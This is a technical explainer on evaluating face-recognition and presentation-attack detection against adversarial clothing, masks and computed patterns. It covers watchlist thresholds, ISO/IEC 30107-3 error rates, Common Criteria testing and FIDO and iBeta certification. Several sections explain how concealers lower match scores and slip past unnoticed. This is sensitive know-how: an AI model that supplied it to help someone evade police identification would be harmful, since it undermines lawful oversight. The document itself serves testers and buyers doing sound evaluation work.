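# Testing vision systems against adversarial clothing, accessories and carried objects

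## How vision systems recognise people and objects, and what an attacker wants

People wear or carry adversarial clothing, accessories and objects to make a camera system fail. The system may miss the person, fail to recognise them, or match them to somebody else. Some of these items are ordinary, such as a scarf or a photograph of another face, while others carry a printed pattern computed to fool a machine-learning model.

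Two research communities study adversarial clothing, accessories and carried objects. Biometrics engineers build systems that recognise people by their bodies or behaviour. They use the term *presentation attack* for showing an object, or one's own altered features or behaviour, to a biometric sensor to interfere with the system's operation. The object is a *presentation attack instrument* (PAI). Machine-learning researchers came to the subject after finding that small computed changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. They call the altered image an *adversarial example*. Both groups attack the same chain of components, and a result measured at one component often does not carry over to the next.

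### From the camera to the officer

Police live facial recognition is a useful example because its operators publish a lot about it. The Metropolitan Police in London credit it with helping to arrest around 2,500 wanted people since the start of 2024, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). The High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe how it works in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. Cameras capture the faces of people in a public place, and software turns each face into numerical values and compares them with the values for people the police are looking for. If a similarity score reaches a pre-set level, the software alerts officers, who examine the two images and decide what to do.

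A face recognition system can recognise a wanted man in the street only when he is in its zone of recognition. Immigration Enforcement, a Home Office body that uses police equipment of this kind at UK ports, defines this zone in its *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026) as the part of the camera's view where conditions are good enough for face recognition. This typically requires 50 to 100 pixels between the centres of the eyes. The lens, the sensor and video compression all alter the appearance of whatever he is wearing before any recognition software receives the image. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) report in *Face De-Identification*, a survey of ways to hide identity in images, that patterns designed without modelling these steps lose much of their effect after realistic capture.

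A *detector* then searches each frame for faces. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a confidence score for how strongly the model rates the box as containing a face. Detectors for whole people, bags or vehicles work the same way, with a class label on each box. The model usually proposes many overlapping boxes, and a later step discards those that score below a cut-off and merges the duplicates. If the best box around the man scores 0.48 and the cut-off is 0.50, the rest of the system receives nothing about him from that frame.

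A *tracker* links the boxes from successive frames into a path and gives the path an identity number. Missing a person in one frame may not matter, since the person is in view for several seconds. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) build their survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, around this point. An attack that suppresses detection in one frame may have little practical effect if the system detects the person again in later frames, but one that makes the tracker swap two people's identity numbers can do lasting damage even though the system still detects both of them.

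The *encounter*, one person's whole passage through the camera's view, is often a more useful unit than the single frame. Suppose an object defeats the system in 95% of frames, the passage lasts 60 frames, and the system needs only one successful frame to raise an alert. If the frames were independent, the person would get through without an alert only about 5% of the time (0.95 to the power 60 is 0.046). Neighbouring frames are much alike, so the true figure would be higher, but a tester can't tell from the per-frame result alone where it lies between 5% and 95%.

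For each usable face, the software next locates the eyes, nose and mouth, then rotates and scales the picture to a standard position. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, cite a rise in the accuracy of one recogniser, FaceNet, from 98.87% to 99.63% with this step, called alignment, which removes about two thirds of its errors.

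A *recogniser* then converts the aligned face into an *embedding*, a list of numbers typically a few hundred entries long. Training arranges these lists so that pictures of one person lie close together and pictures of different people lie far apart. No single entry represents a feature such as nose length or eye colour. Gait models, which recognise people by their walk, similarly condense a sequence of silhouettes (the person's outline against the background) or skeletons (the estimated positions of the joints) into one embedding. Person re-identification models do the same for clothes and build, so that an operator can find a passer-by again on another camera. All three kinds of model recognise people by measuring how close two embeddings are.

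### How a small drop in score loses a match

A common measure for faces is *cosine similarity*. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

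As a toy example, suppose each embedding has three entries. The watchlist holds (0.6, 0.8, 0) for the wanted man, and a clear view of him on the street gives (0.8, 0.6, 0). Both lists have length 1, so the similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. This is above the threshold of 0.64, so the software raises an alert. He then puts on something that moves his embedding to (0.48, 0.36, 0.8), which also has length 1. The first two entries have shrunk, and a large third entry has appeared that does not come from his face. The similarity falls to 0.6 × 0.48 + 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.576. The detector still finds him and he still resembles his reference picture, but no officer gets an alert because the score is below 0.64.

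The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the threshold of 0.64 for every entry. A supplier's score need not be a cosine, and the number means nothing on another product. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists thresholds between 2.987 and 3.358 for one algorithm that it tested. Raising the threshold from the lowest to the highest, an increase of about 12%, cut the false match rate in the calibration group from 0.3 to 0.0003.

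A stricter threshold makes the system miss more people on the watchlist. In 2022 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the police system by sending volunteers through the crowds at five deployments. According to Immigration Enforcement, at a threshold of 0.60 and with a watchlist of 10,000, the system recognised 89% of listed volunteers and wrongly matched 0.017% of people who were not on the list. The Metropolitan Police estimated 41,000 faces at Oxford Circus on 12 February 2026, which at 0.017% would mean about seven false alerts in an afternoon. The laboratory found no false matches at 0.64, the setting Immigration Enforcement uses.

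However, the policy document gives the 89% figure only for a threshold of 0.60. Recognition at the stricter setting cannot be better and is probably worse, so a buyer should ask for both error rates at the threshold in use. The 89% figure is also a baseline for judging any attack. Volunteers who were not trying to hide went unrecognised 11% of the time, so a garment whose wearer goes unrecognised in 11% of passages has had no effect.

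After an alert, a person compares the pictures. This check catches some errors, but someone who is wrongly matched can still face police questioning. In February 2024 the London system matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer community worker, to his brother, who was on the watchlist. According to Holgate and Farbey, officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints.

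Missed matches get no such review, because there is no alert for an officer to examine. In Leytonstone on 5 August 2026, the Metropolitan Police compared an estimated 1,699 faces with a watchlist of 18,145 and had no alerts. Either no wanted person passed the cameras or the system missed one. The force's table lists true and false alerts but not missed people, who can't be counted in routine operation. To measure misses, testers can put known people, such as staff, on a separate test list, send them through the crowd and count the alerts, as Immigration Enforcement describes. Without this test, the published figures would still look excellent even if a garment hid its wearers from the system every time.

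### The same object in different systems

Face recognition serves several purposes, and an object that helps an attacker in one may be useless in another. *Verification* is a one-to-one comparison in which a person claims an identity, for instance by presenting a passport, and the system checks the face against that one record. In *positive identification*, the person makes no claim but wants the system to find them, as at an office door that opens for any enrolled employee. In *negative identification*, such as a police watchlist or a search for applicants who already hold a passport under another name, the person wants to avoid a match.

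| Effect of the object | Verification | Positive identification | Watchlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the wearer's score against their own record | The system turns the wearer away: no gain | The door stays shut: no gain | No alert: the attack succeeds |
| Raises the wearer's score against a chosen enrolled person | The system accepts the wearer as that person: the attack succeeds | The door opens under the wrong name: the attack succeeds | An alert for the wrong person: useful only as a decoy |
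| Stops the detector finding a face | No comparison, no entry | No comparison, no entry | No alert: the attack succeeds, unless staff notice |

NIST (2021) distinguishes identification, which uses a threshold above zero, from investigation, which uses a threshold of zero. In an investigation, the system returns its best candidates, however low they score, and a person reviews them. The man in the toy example escaped the live alert with a score of 0.576. If detectives later search a still from the same camera and nobody else in the database scores higher, he will top the list. A claim that an object "defeats face recognition" is therefore incomplete unless the use and the threshold are specified.

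Suppliers' rules of thumb about thresholds need checking for the same reason. Innovatrics, a biometrics company, states in its product manual that border control and secure access typically prioritise few false matches, while watchlists prioritise few misses. British watchlist practice leans the other way. Immigration Enforcement warns users and suppliers against focusing too much on the recognition rate, because officers can handle only so many false alerts. Accepting more misses to limit false alerts is sensible when policing a crowd, but it also means that someone hiding their identity doesn't have to lower their match score as far to avoid recognition.

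### What the attacker wants

The two main kinds of attacker in biometrics are the *concealer*, who wants to avoid being recognised as themselves, and the *impostor*, who wants to be recognised as someone else. Kilany and Mahfouz call these attacks obfuscation and impersonation respectively, and the testing standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines separate error rates for them.

Impersonation is generally harder than concealment. In the toy example, a concealer can push the embedding in any direction that brings the score below 0.64, but an impostor has to bring it close to one particular record. Suppose that record is (0, 0.28, 0.96). The man's uncovered face scores 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.168 against it, far below the threshold. With the object on, he scores 0.36 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.87, and the system takes him for that other person. This happened by chance, because the object gave his embedding a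 large third entry and the record also has one. An impostor would have to design an object that produces such a match.

A plain object detector does not identify people, so an attacker has no identity to hide or borrow. Concealment then means that the detector draws no box around the person or the carried object. An attacker may instead want to cause false detections, in either a detector or a recogniser. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe attacks that flood a system with ghost objects or distract its operators. Each false alert takes up an officer's time and can also affect an innocent passer-by, as Mr Thompson's case shows.

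### Covering, copying and computing

*Occlusion* means covering something up. For example, a scarf over the nose and mouth hides information that the recogniser would have used. Occlusion requires no computing and no knowledge of the system, and it affects most recognisers to some degree. People also often occlude their faces without intending an attack, and Immigration Enforcement lists head coverings, eating, smoking and looking down as ordinary "subject factors".

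A *copied face* adds someone's real features with a photograph, a mask or a portrait on a T-shirt. A recogniser that gives it a high score has measured the resemblance correctly, and the mistake is accepting a copy as a person. *Presentation attack detection* (PAD), the component that decides whether a presentation is an attack, is meant to prevent this. Copied faces also appear without an attacker. NIST found tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs on walls among the images in its one-to-many tests, and dealing with the problem images lowered the measured miss rates of all the algorithms.

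An *adversarial pattern* is a print or shape computed to cause a chosen error in a machine-learning model. It need not cover the face or resemble one. Much of the research concerns changes to digital images that are too faint for people to notice, but these are of little use to a person in the street, who cannot edit the camera's pixels. A worn pattern has to work despite the effects of printing, folds, distance and the camera, and it is usually easy to see.

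One object can do more than one of these things. Spectacle frames with a computed print also hide part of the face, so if recognition drops, the print may not be the cause. A tester can check by repeating the trial with the same frames in a plain colour and again with a random print. The cause affects the remedy, because retraining may reduce the effect of a computed pattern but cannot recover details that the object covers.

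### What the attacker knows

In a *white-box attack* the attacker has full access to the model, which for Kilany and Mahfouz includes its architecture, parameters, gradients and defences. The gradients show how each small change to the image would change the score, so the attacker can improve a pattern step by step. A *black-box attack* doesn't use the model's internals. Some black-box attackers send pictures to the system and learn from its outputs. Others compute the pattern on a model they have and hope it also fools the target, which is called a *transferred* attack. Transfer happens because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses, though patterns are often less effective on the target. A supplier's report that patterns made on a public model failed against its product is evidence about those patterns, but a stronger pattern may still exist, and an attacker who obtained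 the product's own model would be much better placed to find it.

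## What the presentation attack standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 requires

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection and reporting the results. The current text is the second edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). It replaced the 2017 edition and added an error rate called RIAPAR and an annex on people's roles in a test. The Czech national edition, ISO/IEC (2024), contains the same requirements in English.

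Only evaluations, not products, can conform to ISO/IEC 30107-3. The conformance clause lists rules for planning, running and reporting a test, but none of them sets a maximum error rate. A laboratory could find that a camera accepts every mask it tests and still write a fully conformant report. A buyer who sees a product advertised as "ISO 30107-3 compliant" can conclude at most that somebody tested it by these rules. Certification schemes add the limits a product must meet to pass.

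No revision appears to be under way. ISO/IEC's catalogue page lists the second edition as published and shows no successor. *SC 37 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 37, 2025), from the committee responsible for the standard, does not include a revision among its current and new projects for September 2025 to August 2026. That period has now ended, so anyone writing the standard into a contract should check the catalogue again and name the edition.

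### What the evaluator must declare

An evaluator must state whether the test concerns impostors or concealers, because an impostor typically has to get past PAD and any image quality check and then match the target's record, while a concealer doesn't need to match anything. Either can use any kind of object, so "we tested masks" doesn't make the attacker's aim clear.

The report must also identify the evaluation as one of three types that ISO/IEC distinguishes. A generic evaluation covers any device and is not tailored to a particular application. An application-focused evaluation uses attacks that suit a given use, such as an unattended door. A product-specific evaluation tests a supplier's claim about a specific category of attack. Testing a product only against printed photographs is legitimate, but the results don't show how it handles other attacks.

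An attack type includes the species of instrument, the attacker's aim, the degree of supervision and how the person interacts with the camera. The same mask therefore counts as two attack types if it is worn at an unattended door and in front of a guard, and a result for one may not hold for the other.

An annex classifies known attacks, including ski masks, false facial hair, make-up and theatrical masks, and things people do with their own bodies, such as making an extreme facial expression or walking abnormally. A volunteer who changes his walk to avoid recognition is therefore making an attack, and the evaluator may not count his walk as a genuine presentation that went badly. The annex also includes synthetic characteristics derived by reverse engineering the coding method, which need not resemble a person. This describes many computed adversarial patterns well enough, though the annex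 doesn't list adversarial patterns by name.

A plain object detector is not a biometric system. A tester can apply many of the standard's methods to one, but the result is not a conformant PAD evaluation.

The evaluator must then describe the *item under test*, including every configuration and setting, and say how much he knew about the PAD inside it. The item belongs to one of three levels:

| Item under test | What the evaluator can observe | Main result for attacks |
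|---|---|---|
| PAD subsystem | An explicit decision or score from PAD | Did PAD take the attack for a genuine presentation? |
| Data capture subsystem | Only whether the device acquired a usable sample | Did the device acquire a sample from the attack? |
| Full system | The outcome after comparison with stored records | Did the attacker get the outcome he wanted? |

At the middle level, if a camera doesn't acquire a sample from a man in a mask, the evaluator can't tell whether it detected the mask or rejected the image for poor quality. A supplier who cites such refusals as proof of good PAD is overstating what the test showed.

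ISO/IEC warns that even slight changes in hardware or software could make earlier measurements useless. The version and configuration are therefore the first things to compare between a test report and a supplier's offer.

### When a presentation begins and ends

The standard requires the evaluator to define when a presentation begins and ends. A presentation can be a single attempt, a transaction of several attempts or another type of interaction. An encounter with a street camera can therefore count as one presentation if the report defines it that way.

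The evaluator must also define a *non-response*, in which the system doesn't react, and state when it counts as an error. The standard's example, a device that shows no biometric image within five seconds, is meant for a device with a waiting user. The standard notes that a high rate of non-response to attacks can be good for the system's designer, and that a concealer whose artefact yields no usable features may trigger another attempt or a manual check.

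This reasoning works at a border gate, where a traveller without a result stays put, but not for a watchlist camera in the street, where a wearer whose face the software never finds walks on. A tester of such a camera should count an undetected face as a success for the concealer and say so in the report.

A test also needs a definition of genuine presentations, and reasons for that definition. ISO/IEC gives the example of a supplier who defines a proper fingerprint presentation as one with clean fingers. Excluding everybody with dirty fingers would make the device look better than it will be in use. The equivalent for faces would be to leave out people with hats, scarves or thick glasses. These are the people PAD is most likely to mistake for attackers, so excluding them makes the measured false alarm rate too low.

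For an identification system, the report must also record whether the system performs positive or negative identification, what quality thresholds it uses, whether the test subjects were in the database, how closely an operator watches, and whether the operator reviews the candidates the system returns. If a test leaves out the operator's review, its results cover only the software's performance.

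### Recording the objects and the people who wear them

The standard treats making an artefact as part of the experiment. The test report must describe how the makers produced and prepared each species, how much skill and time this took, how consistently they could repeat it, where the biometric characteristics came from, whether the method is public, and what changed during the evaluation. It must also state whether they adapted the artefacts to a particular wearer or system.

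For an adversarial pattern, that last item should show whether the laboratory computed it on the product itself or on another model. If the report lists only "T-shirt with adversarial print", a reader can't judge how hard the laboratory tried.

The evaluator must then report how much training the wearers had, how many times each artefact was presented, and how closely it was scrutinised. Artefacts also differ in durability. A gelatine fingerprint wears out sooner than a silicone one, and a printed shirt probably changes with creasing and washing.

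The standard groups results by *species* and *series*. A species contains objects made by the same method from different people's characteristics, while a series contains objects made by the same method from one person's characteristics. Ten shirts printed by one process with ten different portraits form one species and ten series. If all ten shirts have the same portrait, they form one series. A hundred presentations of a single mask provide little evidence about masks in general, because the uncertainty also depends on how many objects and people the test included.

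The standard distinguishes four roles. The *creator* designs and makes the instruments, the *source* is the person whose features the instruments copy, and the *presenter* shows them to the camera. The *test subject* makes the genuine presentations and those in which they deliberately alter their own features or behaviour. The test report must give the number of people in each role, their experience with attacks, and any overlap between roles. Creators sometimes present their own instruments because they know best how to use them, which can raise the attack success rate.

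Who is enrolled, meaning who has a record in the system, can invalidate a full-system test. Suppose Anna wears a partial mask of Ben and tries to open a door as Ben. The evaluator has to enrol Ben, but the system must not compare the masked Anna with a reference of her own. Otherwise it might match the part of her real face that shows beneath the mask and open the door, and the laboratory would wrongly record a successful impersonation.

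With concealers, the evaluator must do the opposite and enrol the presenter. If Anna wants to hide from a watchlist but isn't on it, the system will return no match whatever she wears, so even an ordinary coat would have a 100% success rate at concealing her.

### Six error rates from one invented test

The following example compares the error rates using one set of invented figures. Suppose a laboratory tests a face recognition product that can run in two modes, either checking the identities people claim at a door or checking camera images against a watchlist. The laboratory has access to the PAD decision. In both modes, the software drops any presentation that PAD flags as an attack, without comparing it to anything.

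| Presentations | Number | PAD takes them for genuine | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees with nothing to hide | 400 | 388 | Door rejects 20 |
| Impostors in printed-face T-shirts | 100 | 4 | Door accepts 3 as the target |
| Impostors in masks | 100 | 30 | Door accepts 21 as the target |
| Concealers in patterned glasses | 100 | 70 | Door rejects 75; watchlist search misses 80 |

The laboratory ran each picture of the concealers through both modes, so the last row gives two outcomes. The rates follow from simple counts.

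| Rate | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| APCER | 1 − (attacks PAD flags ÷ all attacks of the species) | T-shirts 1 − 96/100 = 4%; masks 1 − 70/100 = 30%; glasses 1 − 30/100 = 70% |
| BPCER | genuine presentations PAD flags ÷ all genuine presentations | 12/400 = 3% |
| IAPAR | impostor attacks the system accepts ÷ all impostor attacks of the species | T-shirts 3/100 = 3%; masks 21/100 = 21% |
| RIAPAR | IAPAR + false reject rate, at the same threshold | T-shirts 3% + 5% = 8%; masks 21% + 5% = 26% |
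| CAPRR | concealer attacks the verification system rejects ÷ all concealer attacks of the species | 75/100 = 75% |
| CAPNIR | concealer attacks for which the search doesn't return the concealer ÷ all concealer attacks of the species | 80/100 = 80% |

The *attack presentation classification error rate* (APCER) and the *bona fide presentation classification error rate* (BPCER) describe PAD alone. The standard assigns each presentation a 1 if PAD classifies it as an attack and a 0 if PAD classifies it as genuine, so the average of these values is the share of presentations that PAD flags as attacks. BPCER is this share for genuine presentations. The APCER formula subtracts the share from 1 because, for attacks, it is the detection rate rather than the error rate.

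The *impostor attack presentation accept rate* (IAPAR) measures how often an impostor attack gets through the whole system. Here it can't exceed APCER, because an impostor has to pass PAD before the comparison. Of the 30 masks that got past PAD, 21 matched the target and 9 didn't. If a supplier reports only the 21% IAPAR, the buyer doesn't learn that PAD missed 30% of the masks. The other nine might also succeed if they looked more like the target, without any change in PAD.

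The false reject rate is the share of genuine claims that the system rejects, here 20 out of 400, or 5%. Twelve of these rejections came from PAD and eight from the comparison. The *relative impostor attack presentation accept rate* (RIAPAR) adds this 5% to IAPAR.

The *concealer attack presentation reject rate* (CAPRR) is relevant when someone wants the system to reject them. ISO/IEC gives the case of a person who is compelled to unlock a device. PAD helps this person by adding another way to be rejected. In the example with the glasses, 30 of the 75 rejections happened because PAD flagged the glasses, and the other 45 because the face didn't match.

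The *concealer attack presentation non-identification rate* (CAPNIR) has the same feature, with worse consequences. Of the 80 misses, 30 are presentations that PAD correctly flagged but the software then dropped, so the wanted person got through despite the detection. If the product instead sent an officer an alert for each flagged presentation, only 50 of the 100 would pass unnoticed. CAPNIR would stay at 80% because it measures how often the search fails to return the concealer's identity, whether or not an officer stops him. Buyers of a watchlist system should therefore ask what happens after PAD flags someone.

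ISO/IEC 30107-3 requires a baseline for CAPNIR: the false negative identification rate, or the share of searches that miss an enrolled person who isn't attacking. If the product misses the same people in 8% of searches when they aren't wearing the glasses, the glasses account for at most 72 percentage points of the 80% CAPNIR.

In tests of positive identification, the evaluator reports the *impostor attack presentation identification rate* (IAPIR), the share of attacks in which the search returns the targeted person or, in some uses, anyone. In tests of a data capture subsystem, the evaluator reports the *attack presentation acquisition rate* (APAR), the share of attacks from which the device acquires a sample of sufficient quality.

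### Why the worst species counts

The pooled error rate for the three species in the example depends on how many presentations of each the laboratory chose to run. PAD missed 104 of 300 attacks, or 35%. If the laboratory had run 1,000 T-shirt presentations instead of 100, with the same 4% error rate, PAD would have missed 140 of 1,200 attacks, or 12%, even though the product was no better and the glasses still passed 70% of the time.

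Evaluators must report APCER for each species separately, because an overall rate can hide a species that the system never detects. ISO/IEC illustrates this with two systems and ten species. The first system detects 90% of all attacks, but it detects every presentation of nine species and none of the tenth. The second detects 85% of the presentations of each species, and so 85% overall.

An attacker who finds out about the tenth species can defeat the first system every time. Its worst APCER is 100%, against 15% for the second system, so it is the worse of the two in a security analysis. The first system becomes the better one if something outside it keeps attackers from using the tenth species, such as a guard who would notice a full-head mask. The supplier then has to show that the guard exists and notices such masks, because the PAD result alone no longer supports the claim.

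To summarise performance in one number, the standard recommends the APCER of the most successful species within a given *attack potential*, a rating of the effort an attack needs. Suppose evaluators rate the T-shirts as basic, the masks as enhanced-basic and the glasses as moderate. Each level includes the easier attacks below it, so the APCER is 4% at the basic level, 30% at enhanced-basic and 70% at moderate.

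The standard recommends reporting the maximum on the reasoning that an attacker will pick the best instrument within his means. An attacker who chose at random, or took whatever was easiest to make, would succeed less often than the maximum suggests. ISO/IEC acknowledges this but considers the maximum more reliable for security decisions, partly because real attackers may use instruments that the laboratory never tried. Reporting by species is compulsory, so a conformant report may omit the maximum but must contain the numbers needed to calculate it.

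### Why APCER and BPCER stay apart

Researchers sometimes average APCER and BPCER into a "half-total error rate", but a report that gives this aggregate does not conform to the standard. For the masks in the example, the average is (30% + 3%) ÷ 2 = 16.5%. A second product with an APCER of 3% and a BPCER of 30% has the same average, but its errors have different consequences. The first product lets three in ten masks past PAD, which is a security problem, while the second causes queues at the door by flagging three in ten honest employees.

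The evaluator may instead report BPCER at a fixed APCER. BPCER20, for example, is the share of genuine presentations that PAD flags when its threshold gives an APCER of 5%, or one in 20. This is also a single figure, but readers can see the security level at which it was measured. Where PAD produces scores, a curve of the two rates across all thresholds provides more information.

RIAPAR is harder to defend because it adds IAPAR, a security error, to the false reject rate, a convenience error. The standard forbids much the same thing for PAD. RIAPAR was introduced to show when a low IAPAR comes from a threshold too strict for practical use. In the paper's example, a very strict threshold brings IAPAR down to 0%, but the system also rejects 65% of genuine users, so RIAPAR is 65%. A more usable threshold gives an IAPAR of 41% and a false reject rate of 1%, for a RIAPAR of 42%.

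RIAPAR therefore exposes a supplier who uses a perfect IAPAR to hide an unusable system. But the setting with the lower, better RIAPAR also accepts 41% of attacks. A pathogen laboratory might choose the other setting and pay a guard to let in the rejected staff. The paper also gives an example where the choice is easier, in which an optimised threshold produces an IAPAR of 3% and a false reject rate of 4%, for a RIAPAR of 7%. RIAPAR is compulsory in full-system verification tests against impostors, but it is safe to use only when the IAPAR and false reject rate are reported with it.

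### What a conformant result leaves open

The standard states that the measured performance of a PAD subsystem gives no information about its effectiveness against attacks that the laboratory didn't test. Adding a new species of attack to the test can raise the APCER from 0% to 100%. Ordinary recognition tests have this problem to a lesser degree, because adding more volunteers from the same population should barely change the error rates.

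A laboratory cannot test every possible attack. ISO/IEC points out that fingerprint artefacts vary in material, age, thickness, moisture and temperature, so it is easy to define tens of thousands of species. A proper statistical analysis would need hundreds of thousands of presentations, and its error rates still wouldn't apply to a different set of materials. Adversarial patterns are probably at least as hard to test exhaustively, since an attacker can compute a new one whenever the model or the defence changes.

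Results also depend on who runs the test. An APCER above zero for a species proves only that the attack can succeed, and a more skilled tester may get a higher figure. Laboratories won't necessarily reproduce each other's error rates. If one supplier reports 2% from one laboratory and a competitor reports 4% from another, the difference is not a basis for choosing between them.

The standard excludes system-level security and vulnerability assessment, as well as any attack that doesn't take place at the capture device. Feeding a false video into the software behind the camera is an *injection attack*, which a PAD test doesn't cover. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 37 and the security committee SC 27 are developing a separate standard, ISO/IEC 25456, for detecting injection attacks.

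### From measuring error rates to trying to break in

Vulnerability assessment comes from the *Common Criteria*, a separate international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. A supplier lists the security functions its product provides, and an independent evaluator examines them to a chosen depth. A deeper evaluation requires the evaluator to imitate a more capable attacker. Part 3 of ISO/IEC 19989, *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020), gives the specialised guidance on PAD for biometric products.

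The Common Criteria don't require every biometric product to have PAD. A border control system that an officer constantly watches may not need it, while a cash machine that relies on biometrics alone is more likely to. If a product has PAD, the evaluator must examine it twice.

The evaluator starts with a functional test, presenting a standard set of attack instruments and measuring whether PAD performs within the required limits. ISO/IEC 30107-3 supplies the test methods, and ISO/IEC 19989-3 adds clauses on minimum test sizes, maximum error rates and criteria for passing. The evaluation stops if the product fails, because there is little point in looking for subtle weaknesses in a detector that misses ordinary attacks.

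In the vulnerability assessment, the evaluator tries to get past PAD by any means within the rated attack potential. The evaluator starts from well-known attacks, invents others and varies the instruments to make them work better. As a basic rule, one repeatable success within that potential is enough to fail the product. ISO/IEC describes a product that passes the functional test with good error rates but fails the evaluation because the evaluator then builds a "golden fake" that reproducibly defeats it.

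The T-shirts in the invented test show how the two results can diverge. Their APCER was 4%, which may well fall within a functional limit. But suppose the laboratory used 25 shirts, each worn four times, and all four successes came from the same shirt. The average over the species makes the product look robust, even though that shirt worked every time and an attacker needs only one. A conformant report would contain evidence of this, because evaluators must break down the detections and misses by series and source as well as by species.

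A laboratory that is not doing a full Common Criteria evaluation can still follow the standard's suggestion to test in two phases. The first phase is broad, and the second concentrates on every attack instrument that succeeded at least once. The evaluator should also try to improve instruments that narrowly fail. Under the strictest version, any attack that presentation attack detection (PAD) misclassifies at least twice counts as successful. This procedure tests adversarial clothing much more thoroughly than wearing each of a fixed set of shirts once.

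### Rating how hard an attack is

Nearly every product would fail under the one-success rule if evaluators had unlimited time and money, so the result depends largely on the rating of attack potential. The guidance for biometrics uses six levels: minimal, basic, enhanced-basic, moderate, high and beyond high. If a product claims resistance to attacks of moderate potential, a successful attack that needs high potential doesn't make it fail.

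The points scheme behind these ratings comes from BEAT (Biometric Evaluation and Testing), a European research project. According to ISO/IEC, it scores elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to the product, access to the target's biometric characteristic, and success rate. BEAT's own *Metrics for direct attacks* has a somewhat different list, which includes time, expertise, knowledge, equipment and window of opportunity. A report that gives a points score should therefore state which version of the scheme was used.

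The scheme scores the effort of working out an attack separately from the effort of carrying it out. This matters for computed patterns, which may take an expert months to develop but can then be printed by anyone in an afternoon. Suppose, with invented points, that developing a pattern scores 9 and using it scores 3, for a total of 12, and that the vendor claims the product resists attacks scoring up to 10. The attack is above the rated level, so the product passes. If somebody then publishes the pattern and the first score drops to 2, the total falls to 5, and the product would fail against the same shirt even though its software has not changed. Ratings should therefore be dated, and buyers should ask what attack information has become public since then.

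The security standards are also less settled than ISO/IEC 30107-3. ISO/IEC 19989-3 has been under periodic review since July 2025, and it refers specifically to the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3, which had no RIAPAR. It also builds on ISO/IEC 19792, whose second edition, *General principles, requirements and guidance for security evaluation of biometric systems*, came out in 2025. A new version of the framework in part 1 is at the committee draft stage. Until these standards are aligned, a report that cites "ISO/IEC 19989 and 30107-3" should give the year of each.

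There is no standard attack potential rating for adversarial patterns yet. The draft ISO/IEC 25959 would define an attack potential table for image recognition based on deep learning, including face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance. It was still a working draft in March 2026, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG3_LIAISON_STATEMENT_TO_CCUF_Nurnberg_March_2026* (2026). For now, an evaluator who rates a patterned shirt as "moderate" has to adapt a scheme designed for masks and fake fingers, and should show the scores so that others can challenge them.

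## Certification schemes and public evaluations, and the attacks they leave out

ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no maximum error rate, so a product can pass or fail only under a scheme that adds one. Two well-known schemes come from the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops alternatives to passwords, and iBeta, a commercial testing laboratory.

The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) covers two programmes. One certifies the biometric component of a login device, such as the face or fingerprint reader in a phone. The other certifies software that compares a selfie with the photograph in an identity document. The iBeta figures below come from the laboratory's *PAD Testing* (2022), and a buyer should check them against iBeta's current terms.

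| Scheme | Attack species for faces | People and presentations | Effort limit | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO component, BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 6 from Level A (photographs on paper or a screen, simple deepfakes) and 8 from Level B (paper masks, videos of the person) | 15 people; 150 per species; 2,100 in all | Level A: a day, a layman, standard equipment. Level B: a week, a proficient attacker, specialised equipment | IAPAR of at most 15% for each species |
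| FIDO component, BioLevels 2 and 2+ | As above | As above | As above | At most 7% for each species |
| FIDO selfie comparison | As above | As above | As above | At most 7% for each species and 4% overall |
| iBeta Level 1 | 6, typically photographs, paper masks and short videos | PAD alone: 10 people, 900 presentations. Full system: 6 people, 360 | $30 of material per species | 0% |
| iBeta Level 2 | 5, typically silicone, latex or resin masks and 3D animation | PAD alone: 10 people, 750 presentations. Full system: 6 people, 300 | $300 of material per species | 1% |

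Google's Android classes and NIST's guideline SP 800-63B-4 also set requirements for biometrics, the first for unlocking a phone and the second for logging in to online services. Both therefore deal with someone who claims an identity at a device, as the FIDO schemes do. If a supplier cites either one, the buyer should ask which edition, which class or level, and which error limit applied.

### What a pass allows

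In a FIDO test, 15 volunteers enrol, and the laboratory makes one attack instrument per volunteer for each of the 14 species. It presents each of these 210 objects ten times. Every species has to meet the 7% limit separately, and the selfie programme also sets an overall limit of 4%. A product that accepted ten attacks from every species would meet the 7% limit for each, but its 140 errors would exceed the 84 that the overall limit allows.

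The 7% limit permits ten errors in 150 presentations, and the laboratory presents each object ten times. A product could therefore accept one volunteer's paper mask all ten times and still pass. The same product would probably fail a Common Criteria vulnerability assessment because of that mask.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. For ordinary false accepts and false rejects, FIDO requires the upper end of an 80% confidence interval to be below the limit, but it compares the IAPAR directly with the limit. Even if the presentations were independent, ten successes in 150 would be consistent with a true rate from about 4% to 12%. The FIDO Alliance expects suppliers to aim well below the limit so that they don't fail by chance.

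An attacker may also get several tries. FIDO limits users of selfie comparison to five transactions, but laboratories measure the IAPAR per transaction. If each try had a 7% chance of success and the tries were independent, an attacker with five tries would get in about 30% of the time (1 − 0.93⁵). The true figure is probably lower, because a mask that fails once is likely to fail again.

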